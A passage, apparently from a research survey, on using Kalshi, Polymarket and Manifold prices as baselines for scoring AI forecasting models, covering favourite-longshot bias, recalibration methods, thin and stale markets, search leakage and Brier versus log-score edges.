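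Part of longshot buyers' losses comes from the spread. With each market weighted equally, buyers who accepted a seller's offer for a longshot lost 31.2%, while those who posted their own offer and waited lost 3.5%. The mid-price lies between the prices these two groups paid, so a baseline made from mid-prices is probably much less biased than the losses of people who bought at the ask would suggest.

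The error may matter more toward the middle of the price range than at the ends. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that, apart from erratic results on the cheapest contracts, average losses were largest at about 20 to 25 cents and average gains were largest at about 60. A 6% loss at 22 cents means an error of 1.3 percentage points, while the same loss at 5 cents means an error of 0.3. Limiting a benchmark to busy markets doesn't avoid the bias. When the same study sorted purchases by how much trading had already occurred, longshot buyers lost 28.7% in the busiest group and 4.1% in the quietest.

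The category makes a large difference.

| Category | Longshot return, each market equal | Longshot return, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% |
| Technology | −20.7% | −18.9% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% |

Politics and crypto are the only categories where both confidence intervals lie entirely below zero. The gains on sports longshots are very uncertain because both intervals include zero, and the pooled one runs from −75% to +111%. The safest reading is that Polymarket's sports prices show no clear bias in either direction. Other researchers have found a reverse bias, with favourites overpriced, in older baseball and ice hockey betting markets.

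Bürgi and colleagues found the ordinary bias on Kalshi with all categories pooled, and modelled how it differs between makers and takers. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on both exchanges and found mainly persistent underconfidence, meaning prices too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, four components accounted for 87.3% of the variation in calibration: time left, subject, the interaction between the two, and trade size. If that is right, a single correction curve for the whole exchange will be wrong for many of its contracts.

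### The bias changes as settlement approaches

Qiu and Qiu followed Polymarket contracts on the daily high temperature in ten cities. The 2,189 events usually had 7 to 11 mutually exclusive temperature ranges each. Two days before the day's peak temperature, contracts under 10 cents cost about 0.9 percentage points too much. A few hours before the peak, they were slightly too cheap. But six hours before the peak, contracts priced from 75 to 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied.

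The usual correction raises the probability of favourites, so it would have made that second error worse. Tied-up money also doesn't easily explain the early overpricing of longshots, since two days' interest is negligible.

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examines about 23 million Kalshi trades on US basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Prices matched winning frequencies almost perfectly between four hours and half an hour before the end of a game, but they were far too close to 50 cents in the last ten minutes. Hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents in those minutes almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing bets overpay to insure themselves by buying the other side.

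Another possible explanation is that Moshrefi counted time backwards from the actual end of the game, which nobody knows in advance. A hockey team that is a goal behind with three minutes left has to equalise before it can win, and an equaliser usually sends the game into overtime, so those three minutes are no longer among the last ten. Most of the trades left in the final ten-minute group therefore come from games in which the comeback failed, which makes the trailing team's price look too high even if traders judged its chances correctly. This would also fit the error being largest in hockey, where goals are rare. A correction by time should therefore use the scheduled closing date, which forecasters can see, instead of the actual end.

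Moshrefi found another problem, this one in the pricing of parlays, which are single contracts that pay only if several events all happen. If the events are independent, a parlay's price should equal the product of the separate prices. Kalshi's parlays on different games cost more than that, and the excess grew with the number of games, even when the separate prices were well calibrated. A benchmark that includes parlays would have a better baseline if it used the product of the separate prices instead of the parlay price.

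### How to recalibrate a price

Recalibration replaces each price with the frequency at which similar contracts have paid out. The standard version works with log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability *p* is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is 0 at 50%, −2.94 at 5% and +2.94 at 95%. The corrected probability *q* comes from a straight line:

logit(*q*) = *a* + *b* × logit(price)

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the price is unchanged. A slope *b* above 1 moves every probability away from 50%, which corrects a favourite–longshot bias. A negative *a* lowers every probability, which helps on subjects where events happen less often than prices imply, such as the military conflicts in the PNAS study.

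| Price | *a* = 0, *b* = 1.08 | *a* = −0.2, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 30 cents | 28.6% | 26.0% |
| 60 cents | 60.8% | 55.1% |
| 95 cents | 96.0% | 94.0% |

The two corrections are nearly the same at a price of 5 cents but very different at 60, so a researcher can't choose between them using data on longshots alone.

1. Collect contracts that settled before the benchmark's first question. Clean their prices in the same way as the baseline, and read them at a similar point before the scheduled close.
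2. Find the *a* and *b* that give the best average log score on those contracts. This is a logistic regression with one predictor, and machine-learning researchers call it Platt scaling.
3. Keep *a* and *b* fixed and apply them to later contracts. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, rescale the results to sum to 1.
4. Compare the scores of the raw and corrected prices on the later contracts.

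The last step is essential because a fitted curve always looks at least as good as the raw price on the data it was fitted to.

The correction can also depend on which side is called Yes. "Will the Senate pass the bill?" has a natural Yes, but in a match between two teams the label is arbitrary. For matches it makes sense to set *a* to 0, so that swapping the labels doesn't change either team's corrected probability.

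Fitting a correction curve takes a lot of data. A researcher needs about 1,500 independent contracts priced at 5 cents for the difference between a 5% price and a 4% payout rate to equal two standard errors. The real requirement is higher because contracts on the same election or the same day's weather are not independent. Data soon becomes too thin to fit a separate curve for every category and horizon. One compromise is to fit a single curve to all the contracts and adjust it for each category only as far as that category's data support.

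Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher price never means a lower probability, so it can follow shapes that the logit line can't. Suppose equal numbers of contracts at 3, 5 and 8 cents won 2%, 6% and 5% of the time. The last two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and gives 2%, 5.5% and 5.5%. In the final minutes of hockey games, Moshrefi fitted a logit slope of 4.56. With *a* at 0, that slope would turn 40 cents into 14%, still far above the true frequency of nearly zero, which an isotonic curve could match.

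Isotonic regression's extra freedom is risky when data are scarce. If none of the lowest-priced contracts in the earlier data won, it assigns a probability of exactly 0 at those prices, and the baseline gets a log score of negative infinity as soon as a later contract at one of them wins. The logit line has only two parameters to estimate and never gives 0 or 1 for a price strictly between 0 and 1. It is the better default unless there are many thousands of settled contracts and a plot clearly shows that a line won't fit.

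Qiu and Qiu ran the forward test on their weather contracts. They fitted a spline, a smooth curve more flexible than a straight line but less flexible than isotonic regression, to 1,585 events up to the end of May 2026 and tested it on 310 events in July. The log score improved from −1.4450 to −1.4445, and none of the gains on three different scores was statistically significant. These markets had a real error of about 10 points, but it affected too few contracts to move the average much, because most cheap and mid-priced contracts were already close to right.

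### What a correction is worth

If the true chance is *q* and the baseline is *p*, correcting the baseline improves its expected Brier score by (*p* − *q*)². The expected gain in log score is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

For a 5-cent contract with a true chance of 4%, the gains are 0.0001 and about 0.0011 nats.

| Price | True chance | Brier gain | Log gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
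| 5 cents | 4% | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 5 cents | 2.7% | 0.0005 | 0.0066 |
| 22 cents | 20% | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| 85 cents | 75% | 0.0100 | 0.0338 |

The 2.7% row assumes that buyers of a 5-cent contract lose 46% of their money, as the pooled buyers of political longshots did. The bottom row resembles the results for weather favourites.

The superforecasters' edge of 0.017 on ForecastBench was 170 times the gain from correcting a price of 5% to 4%. An ordinary longshot bias can't explain an edge that large, even if every question on the benchmark were a longshot. A stronger bias across the whole price range would matter more. If the correct slope were 1.3, for instance, the true chance would be 5.4% for a 10-cent contract and 25% for a 30-cent contract. Correcting either price would gain 0.002 to 0.003, enough to reverse a close comparison.

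### Which baseline to use

The case for correcting the baseline is that a model can otherwise beat it without knowing anything about the events. If longshots are overpriced, a program that only applies a slope of 1.08 to the shown price will beat the raw price on average. Rounding 3% down to 1% could have the same effect, and so could a habit of doubting dramatic events. A model that cut every forecast about war by a fifth might beat the market on those questions simply because traders overestimate conflict. These adjustments produce better probabilities, which is enough for someone who only wants accurate forecasts. But a reader who sees that a model has beaten the market will probably assume, wrongly in these cases, that it understood something about the particular war or election.

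The argument against correcting the baseline is that the correction depends on a curve, and there is little evidence that the curve is stable. Longshots look overpriced in politics but not in sport, and favourites in the weather markets had the opposite of the usual error. The wrong correction worsens the baseline's score about as much as the right one improves it. For example, if a 5-cent contract really has a 5% chance, changing it to 4% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0001 and the log score by 0.0012. A bad curve therefore makes the model look better against the baseline than it should. A researcher who chooses the curve after seeing the results can also choose the one that gives the more interesting answer. The raw mid-price leaves less room for this, and anyone with the order book can check it.

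On this evidence, evaluations should keep the raw mid-price as the main baseline and also report the model's edge over a recalibrated price. Researchers should publish the recalibration parameters *a* and *b* before scoring any model. Each platform with enough settled questions should have its own recalibration curve, because real-money traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, play-money traders on Manifold and forecasters on Metaculus are different kinds of crowd.

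Suppose the raw price has a Brier score of 0.0770, the recalibrated price 0.0765 and the model 0.0740. The model beats the raw price by 0.0030 and the recalibrated price by 0.0025. Anyone could have gained the other 0.0005 by applying the recalibration curve to the raw price. A model that scored 0.0765 would improve on the raw price only as much as recalibration does. If the recalibrated price scores worse than the raw price on the benchmark's own questions, the curve probably does not generalize to them, and the model's edge over the raw price is the more reliable measure.

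## What if few people trade, or the price is old?

Recalibration corrects errors that many similar contracts share, but a single contract can also have a bad price because few people have traded it or because news has arrived since the last trade. Each of these errors worsens the baseline's expected score, so they add up over many questions instead of canceling out, and every forecaster looks better against the market.

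### How a thin market produces a false probability

When a nearly empty order book has a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 99, the mid-price is a meaningless 50 cents. If the true chance is 5%, a baseline of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while a forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.0475. Nine such questions in a benchmark of 100 would add 0.018 to the forecaster's average edge over the baseline. That is more than the superforecasters' edge on ForecastBench.

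When the spread is wide, Polymarket shows the last trade price instead of the midpoint. This avoids a false 50%, but the last trade may be days old. Le counted trades in 210,608 Kalshi contracts and found a median of 47 per contract, with category medians ranging from 35 in crypto to 127 in politics. For a contract open for three months, 47 trades is about one every two days, and some gaps will be much longer because trades tend to cluster around news.

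Wide spreads are common too, especially on unlikely events. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* reports a median spread on Polymarket of about 4 cents for contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, but 13 to 18 cents for those below 10 cents. A contract with a mid-price under 10 cents and a spread of 15 cents must have a bid below 2.5 cents, so its mid-price is little more than half of whatever the seller asks.

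Manifold, the play-money site, has no spread, because a program called an automated market maker takes the other side of every bet. The program sets the price of Yes at *n*/(*n* + *y*), where *n* and *y* are the numbers of No and Yes shares it holds. Each bet must leave the product of *n* and *y* unchanged. If the program starts with 100 of each, the price is 50%, and a bet of about 10.6 units of play money on Yes raises it to 55%. The price alone doesn't show whether one person or many people have bet.

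In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how long a bet's effect on the price lasts. In 817 Manifold markets, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. No bet cost more than the equivalent of $2. The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points and was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, and in those whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could see another forecast. A follow-up with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results. The experiment doesn't show how quickly traders on Kalshi or Polymarket would correct a wrong price, but it is relevant to ForecastBench, which takes some of its questions from Manifold.

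### What a noisy baseline gives away

Let *q* be the true chance of an event and *Y* its outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose the baseline is *q* + *e*, where *e* is a random error with a mean of zero that carries no information about the outcome. The baseline's expected Brier score is then

E[(*q* + *e* − *Y*)²] = *q*(1 − *q*) + E[*e*²]

Expanding the square also produces a term 2E[*e*(*q* − *Y*)], but this is zero because the error is unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who knew *q* exactly would have an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), so the price's error worsens the baseline's expected score by E[*e*²]. This is 0.01 if the error has a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.0025 if the standard deviation is 0.05.

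A real forecaster also makes errors. If these are independent of the outcome in the same way, and we call them *d*, then

expected edge = E[*e*²] − E[*d*²]

Noise in the price therefore adds the same amount to the edge of every forecaster who doesn't see the price. It leaves their ranking unchanged but can turn a loss to the market into a win. A forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.08 would have an edge of −0.0064 against a perfect price and +0.0036 against a price whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.10.

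A model that is given the price may repeat some of the price's error. If it copies the price exactly, *d* equals *e* and the edge is zero. If its forecast is halfway between the price and the true chance, *d* is half of *e*, and the edge is three-quarters of E[*e*²].

The log score penalises noise more heavily on unlikely events. An error of 5 percentage points, equally likely to be up or down, worsens the baseline's expected log score by 0.005 nats if the true chance is 50% and by 0.016 nats if it is 10%. The expected Brier score worsens by 0.0025 in both cases.

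The bets on Manifold were random, so they created this kind of error. After a week, about 3.7 points of the shift remained, which would worsen a baseline's Brier score by 0.0014 on each affected question. That effect is small, but many thin markets probably contain larger errors than a $2 bet could create.

### Do models do better against thin markets?

The best-known contrast between quieter and busier markets comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model searched the news and made separate forecasts, which another copy then reconciled. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 when shown the market price, and the price itself scored 0.097, an edge of +0.021. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, which still beat the market. On a set of 1,610 questions the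 researchers built from 322 busier markets, the system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111, an edge of −0.015.

This fits the idea that models beat thin markets and lose to busy ones, but the two sets differ in other ways. The busier set covers politics, economics and technology and excludes sports and weather. Its markets also weren't necessarily very busy, because the filter only required them to have been open for at least a week and to have had 5,000 contracts traded, worth at most $5,000. When Alur and colleagues applied the same filter to live markets in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 on the 64 that soon closed, against 0.111 for the price. That sample is too small to show which is more accurate, but it gives no sign that the system always loses to busier markets.

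Halldórsson (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, compared six small or older models with Polymarket prices in 53 markets, divided into three groups by trading volume. The models were less accurate than the price in every group. Their median Brier score was 0.003 to 0.005 worse than the price's in the low-volume group, but typically more than 0.07 worse in the other two.

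Noise in the low-volume prices is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If we treat the medians as averages, the price errors would need a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points to produce it. The low-volume markets may instead have included many near-certain outcomes, on which everyone scores well. For example, if a price is 0.5% and a model's forecast is 7%, the model's score is only 0.005 worse when the event doesn't happen. Halldórsson also grouped the markets by their final volume, which depends partly on news that arrived after the forecasts.

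More trading doesn't always make prices more accurate. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) studied short-term contracts on the TradeSports exchange and found that liquidity did not reduce the gap between prices and outcomes, and sometimes increased it. One possible reason is that people who post offers don't realise they are betting against better-informed traders, so their offers absorb the informed trades and slow the price's response to news.

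### What can be done about a thin market

The simplest remedy is to exclude markets with little trading. Researchers often filter by total volume because it is easy to obtain, but it covers the contract's whole life. A contract that hardly anyone had traded on the day of the forecast can therefore pass the filter because of heavy trading a month later.

The spread at the time of the forecast is a better test. If the true chance lies between the bid and the ask, the mid-price can't be wrong by more than half the spread. With a 10-cent limit on the spread, this error therefore adds at most 0.0025 to a question's expected Brier score, and less than 0.001 on average if the true chance is equally likely to be anywhere in the spread. On Polymarket, however, this limit would exclude more than half of the contracts priced below 10 cents and keep most of those priced near 50 cents. This would probably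 favour the models, because they do worst against the price on unlikely events.

Filtering out thinly traded markets also changes what the benchmark measures. Traders in a busy market have usually read the same news that a model finds by searching, so the model can add little, whereas in a thin market it may be the first to bring the public evidence together. The filter therefore removes the markets most relevant to someone who wants forecasts on obscure questions.

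Depth-weighted prices limit the effect of small orders without excluding any markets. Suppose traders are bidding 20 cents for 500 contracts and asking 40 cents for 500, so the mid-price is 30. Someone then bids 38 cents for a single contract, and the mid-price jumps to 39. A researcher can instead use the average price of trading 100 contracts. Selling them would bring in 20.2 cents each and buying them would cost 40, so the midpoint is 30.1. This method requires a record of the full order book, which many datasets lack, and it can't produce a price where there are no offers.

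Averaging past trade prices, weighted by size, is easier, but it gives the most weight to large trades, which aren't always the most accurate. In Kalshi's political markets, Le fitted a recalibration slope of 1.19 to single-contract trades and 1.74 to trades of more than 100 contracts. Based on the slope alone, a 60-cent price would imply a probability of about 62% after a single-contract trade and 67% after a large one. The gap was not robust on Polymarket.

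Averaging prices over time helps if the errors are short-lived. If price errors add 0.01 to the Brier score, averaging four readings with independent errors would reduce that to 0.0025. But if errors last as long as they did on Manifold, four readings from the same day will all contain nearly the same error. Averaging also delays the response to news. If an announcement at noon raises the chance from 30% to 60%, then at 6 p.m. the average over the previous 24 hours is only 37.5%.

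Averaging prices from two platforms would halve the expected squared error if their errors were independent and equally large. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because traders on one platform can see the price on the other. One platform may also respond to news first, in which case averaging would mix a current price with an older one. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites research in which Polymarket's prices led in politics and entertainment and Kalshi's led in sports. Averaging also requires the same question to appear on both platforms under the same settlement rules. Only 9% of the questions in Rasooly and Rozzi's sample were also on Metaculus.

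A second platform's price can still help measure noise. If the two platforms' errors are independent and equally large, the average squared difference between their prices is twice E[*e*²]. A typical difference of 6 points would therefore imply that price error adds about 0.0018 to the expected Brier score. The actual increase may be larger, because the difference doesn't reveal errors that the platforms share.

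The last remedy is to shrink the price towards a base rate, the share of similar past contracts that settled Yes. In Le's data this was 38% for Kalshi as a whole and 24% for weather. The shrunken baseline is

*w* × price + (1 − *w*) × base rate

The best weight *w* on the price is *V*/(*V* + E[*e*²]), where *V* is the variance of the true chances around the base rate. If the true chances have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the price errors have one of 0.10, *w* is 0.9, and shrinking reduces the excess Brier score only from 0.010 to 0.009. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 0.30, *w* is 0.5, and the excess falls from 0.09 to 0.045.

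Shrinking prices towards the middle is therefore worthwhile only in very thin markets. Elsewhere it can do harm, because correcting a favourite–longshot bias means moving prices away from the middle. Kalshi's political prices, for example, are already too close to 50 cents. A researcher with enough data can fit the recalibration line separately for wide and narrow spreads. A slope below 1 would mean that the prices in that group need shrinking.

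A reasonable rule is to use the mid-price as the baseline when the spread is 10 cents or less, and the base rate when it is wider. Researchers should fix the rule in advance and report results for the two groups of questions separately. A model that beats the baseline only where the spread is wide may be useful, but it hasn't beaten an active market.

### The price and the forecast need the same date

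An old price affects the comparison in the same way as a noisy one. If news moves the true chance from *q*₀ to *q*₁, the expected Brier score of a baseline that still uses *q*₀ is worse than that of an up-to-date one by (*q*₁ − *q*₀)². On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would be released just after July 4. Alur and colleagues show that the price of a contract on Grok 4's release before the end of the year then jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. A model given the announcement on June 28 would easily beat a price from June 26.

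A price taken after the forecast causes the opposite error, because it can reflect news that was not available to the model. ForecastBench's two prices were taken ten days apart, and their Brier scores differ by 0.0076, which is what one would expect if the probabilities moved by a little under 3 percentage points a day.

The mismatch can also arise because the model sees information from after the forecast date. Researchers who test models on past questions usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before that date, but later information can still get through. Alur and colleagues searched for a company's share price with a cutoff of July 2024, and the results included the price from July 2025 because the page had a live data feed. They estimate that 1.65% of their search results revealed later information. Removing every suspicious result barely changed their system's score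 on ForecastBench. Another model, OpenAI's OSS-120b, seemed to beat the market price on the busier markets, scoring 0.108 against 0.111, but about 17% of its searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

Choosing price dates in hindsight causes a less obvious problem. Alur and colleagues counted back from the day each market actually settled, using prices from, for example, 1, 7 and 30 days earlier. Suppose a contract asks whether a minister will resign by December, and the minister resigns in March. The method uses the price from the day before the resignation, a date nobody could have identified at the time. This makes the price look too low and favours forecasters who tend to expect sudden events. Counting forward from the market's opening avoids this problem.

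Some datasets also don't record exactly when trades happened. The Polymarket times in Le's data can be off by about three hours. This hardly matters for a contract with a month to run, but it could make a price from after a goal or an election result look as if it came before, or the reverse.

### TimeSeek: the same markets at five points in their lives

Lee and colleagues designed TimeSeek to show how a model's performance against the price changes over a contract's life. Its 150 Kalshi contracts settled between October 2025 and January 2026, with 30 each from politics, sports, macroeconomics, science and technology, and financial markets. Half had trading volumes below $35,000. The median contract was open for 89 days, and 27% settled Yes.

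The ten models made their forecasts when 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of each contract's life had passed. For the median contract, the first forecast came about 21 hours after opening and the last about 21 hours before closing. Every model made one set of forecasts with web search and one without, for a total of 15,000. The researchers limited searches to pages from before the forecast date and used the price at the time of the forecast as the baseline.

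| Model | All | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.068 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | −0.214 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.252 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Grok 4.1-fast | −0.267 | −0.003 | −0.071 | −0.314 | −0.621 | −0.909 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.312 | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
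| Kimi-k2 | −0.367 | +0.011 | −0.113 | −0.601 | −0.912 | −0.823 |
| Trinity Large | −0.496 | −0.128 | −0.275 | −0.581 | −0.684 | −1.716 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −0.507 | −0.064 | −0.424 | −0.690 | −0.870 | −1.158 |
| Intellect-3 | −0.527 | −0.057 | −0.433 | −0.641 | −0.698 | −1.736 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.615 | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

*Brier skill score against the price, with web search, by share of the contract's life that had passed.*

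Four models beat the price at the first point, only Claude did at the second, and none did after that. By the last point, every model scored below −0.7. Part of this fall comes from dividing by the price's own Brier score, which shrinks as outcomes become clear.

Web search raised every model's overall skill score, by between 0.14 and 0.59, and helped most at the last time point. It changed scores by between −0.08 and +0.21 at the first point and raised them by between 0.73 and 1.71 at the last. By then, models without search were missing months of news, and even those with it could not keep up with the traders. Search made results worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. For example, GPT-5.2's skill score at the first point was +0.125 without search and +0.085 with it.

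Results also varied by subject. Claude beat the price overall in sports (+0.294) and macroeconomics (+0.163), but all ten models did worse than the price in politics and financial markets. In politics, search lowered GPT-5.2's skill score from −0.005 to −0.484.

Lee and colleagues suggest that models do better early in a contract's life because few people have traded yet, so the price doesn't fully reflect public information. This is plausible, but prices also incorporate more news as time passes, and TimeSeek can't separate the two effects. Its $5,000 minimum trading volume doesn't ensure an active market at the first time point, because most of the trading may have come later. Comparing lightly and heavily traded contracts at the same point in their lives would be a better test.

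There are no confidence intervals, and Claude's +0.167 is the highest of ten scores on the same 150 contracts, so luck probably accounts for some of it. The losses near the close are much larger and harder to attribute to luck, although the ten models' results aren't independent because all were tested on the same contracts.

Claude's disagreements with the price show why the missing spreads matter. When the price was between 40 and 60 cents and Claude differed from it by more than 20 points, Claude was closer to the outcome in 81% of 68 cases. When the price was below 10 or above 90 cents, Claude was closer in only 20% of 81 cases. Claude may be better than traders at judging uncertain events, but a price near 50 cents can also come from an order book with almost no offers, and that price is much easier to beat. Recording the bid and ask with each price would let researchers tell these cases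 apart.

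## What does a Brier or log score relative to the market reward?

A forecaster's expected edge on a question depends on the market baseline *b*, the forecast *p* and the true chance *q*. Nobody can observe *q* for a one-off event, but assuming a value for it lets us work out which forecasts should score better or worse than the market on average.

### The expected edge

A forecast's expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and the baseline's is the same with *b* in place of *p*. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

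expected Brier edge = (*b* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²

The edge is positive if the forecast is closer than the price to the true chance. With a price of 0.60 and a forecast of 0.70, the break-even point is therefore 0.65. An equivalent form separates two effects:

expected Brier edge = 2(*p* − *b*)(*q* − *b*) − (*p* − *b*)²

The first term is positive when the forecast and the true chance lie on the same side of the price. The second is a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and the price. Suppose the price is 0.60 and the true chance is 0.70. A forecast of 0.70 gains 0.01, a forecast of 0.80 gains nothing, and a forecast of 0.90 loses 0.03, although all three forecasters correctly thought the price was too low.

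The expected log score of a forecast is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = *q*. The amount by which a forecast falls short of that maximum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also what a price gains from a perfect correction:

KL(*q*‖*p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

It is zero when the forecast equals the true chance and positive otherwise, so it is the log score's counterpart to the squared distance. The edge is again the baseline's shortfall minus the forecaster's:

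expected log edge = KL(*q*‖*b*) − KL(*q*‖*p*)

| True chance | Expected Brier edge | Expected log edge (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.0100 | −0.0226 |
| 0.65 | 0 | −0.0005 |
| 0.70 | +0.0100 | +0.0216 |
| 0.80 | +0.0300 | +0.0658 |

*Price 0.60, forecast 0.70.*

The expected difference in log score between the model and the market is zero when the true probability is about 0.651, so Brier and log scores almost always agree on which forecaster did better in the middle of the probability range.

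Both edges are proper as long as the forecaster can't affect *b*. Its report then doesn't change the baseline's term, so reporting *q* still gives the best expected result. Suppose instead that the forecaster can move the price, and that it agrees with the current price of 0.60, so its best expected edge is zero. If it buys enough contracts to push the price to 0.65 before the researcher records it, an honest forecast of 0.60 has an expected Brier edge of 0.0025.

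Foresight Arena uses the Polymarket mid-price at the deadline for submitting forecasts, so a participant could in principle distort the baseline by trading in the last few minutes. This would be expensive because the benchmark picks heavily traded markets, and it wouldn't improve the participant's rank because a worse baseline raises everyone's edge equally. A forecaster could also exploit a choice between several prices for the same question, so *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* calls for the benchmark's operator to fix one reference price per question.

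### Small errors near 0% and 100%

The two scores differ most on very unlikely and very likely events. A forecaster who corrects a market price of 2% to the true chance of 1% gains 0.0001 in expected Brier score, the same as for correcting 50% to a true 51%. In expected log score, the first correction gains about 0.0031 nats and the second only 0.0002.

For small errors, the expected loss in log score is roughly the squared error divided by 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the event's probability. That divisor is 0.5 for a 50% event and 0.095 for a 5% event, so for the same error, the expected loss is about five times as large on the 5% event.

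The choice between the Brier and log scores can change whether a model beats the market. Suppose the price is 2%, a model's forecast is 0.1%, and the true chance is 0.8%. The model's expected edge over the price is +0.0001 under the Brier score but −0.0049 nats under the log score. On average, the model beats the price under the Brier score if the true chance is below 1.05%, but under the log score only if it is below 0.64%. For each event that happens, the model needs about 94 that don't to make up the loss under the Brier score, and about 156 under the log score.

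An insurer has good reason to prefer the log score, because a 2% risk produces twice as many claims as a 1% risk, yet the Brier score barely differs between the two forecasts. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so an edge in Brier score on that benchmark probably comes mostly from the other half. With the log score, however, a handful of surprises can decide the result.

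A score relative to the market can also reward a model just for forecasting below the exchange's minimum price. Kalshi's contracts trade no lower than 1 cent. If the baseline is 1 cent for an event with a 0.1% chance, a model that forecasts 0.1% gains an average of 0.0067 nats in log score and less than 0.0001 in Brier score.

A forecast of exactly 0% causes a worse problem, because a single miss gives the forecaster an infinitely bad average log score. Researchers therefore clip forecasts, which means moving any that are too close to 0 or 1 to a fixed limit. With the limit of 0.001 used in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, the penalty for a miss at 0% is 6.9 nats, while with a limit of 0.01 it would be 4.6. On a benchmark of 300 questions, that difference changes the average score by 0.0077 nats for each such miss, so researchers should choose the limit before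 they see any results and apply it to both the market price and the model's forecasts.

Clipping leaves the log score proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 0.01% can report 0%, 0.01% or 0.1% and get the same score.

### The log edge as growth in wealth

In 1956 John Kelly showed that a gambler who wants wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run should maximise its expected logarithm. Yang and colleagues derive that, in a prediction market where the Yes and No prices sum to 1, a bettor following this rule who gives Yes a probability *p* puts a share *p* of the money on Yes and 1 − *p* on No, whatever the price.

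If the event happens, the Yes contracts pay out and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by *p*/*b*. If it doesn't, the multiplier is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*). The logarithm of the multiplier equals the log edge on that question. With a price of 0.60 and a forecast of 0.70, wealth either rises by 16.7%, for a log edge of log(1.167) = +0.154, or falls by 25%, for a log edge of log(0.75) = −0.288.

Holding a Yes and a No contract together is the same as holding a dollar in cash, so the bettor in this example, who buys both, is in effect staking 25% of the money on Yes and keeping the rest.

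An average log edge of 0.01 nats would multiply a bettor's wealth by *e*³, or about 20, over 300 successive bets. Nobody could earn that in practice, because many questions are open at the same time and trading costs are high compared with the edge. If the true chance in the example is 0.70, the expected growth is about 2.2% per bet, and Kalshi's standard fee would take roughly a third of it.

The log edge also measures information. Wheatcroft (2019) explains in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that a difference in log scores is the information gained by switching from one forecaster to another, usually expressed in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). On a geometric average over the questions, a forecaster with an average edge of 0.01 nats gave about 1% more probability than the price to what actually happened, for example 50.5% instead of 50%.

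### Resolution gain and calibration gain

A model can beat the market by distinguishing events that happen from events that don't, or by stating more accurate probabilities for groups of events that the market already distinguishes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov separate these for Foresight Arena, whose "Alpha Score" is the Brier edge. They apply Murphy's decomposition to the forecaster and to the price. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it cancels, leaving

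Brier edge = resolution gain + calibration gain

The resolution gain is the forecaster's resolution minus the price's. The calibration gain is the price's calibration error minus the forecaster's.

Suppose half of 100 events happen. The market prices 50 of them at 70 cents and 50 at 30 cents, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second happen. The prices have no calibration error, a resolution of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.21. A model sorts the events better, into two groups of 50 where 80% of one and 20% of the other happen.

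| Model's forecasts | Resolution gain | Calibration gain | Brier edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | +0.0500 | 0 | +0.0500 |
| 95% and 5% | +0.0500 | −0.0225 | +0.0275 |

Overconfidence removes almost half of the model's edge, even though the model sorts the events equally well in both cases. A model can't gain on calibration against a perfectly calibrated market, so any edge has to come from resolution.

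The split also helps identify an edge that comes only from recalibrating the price. A recalibration curve that gives different probabilities to different prices doesn't change how the events are grouped, so all of its edge is calibration gain.

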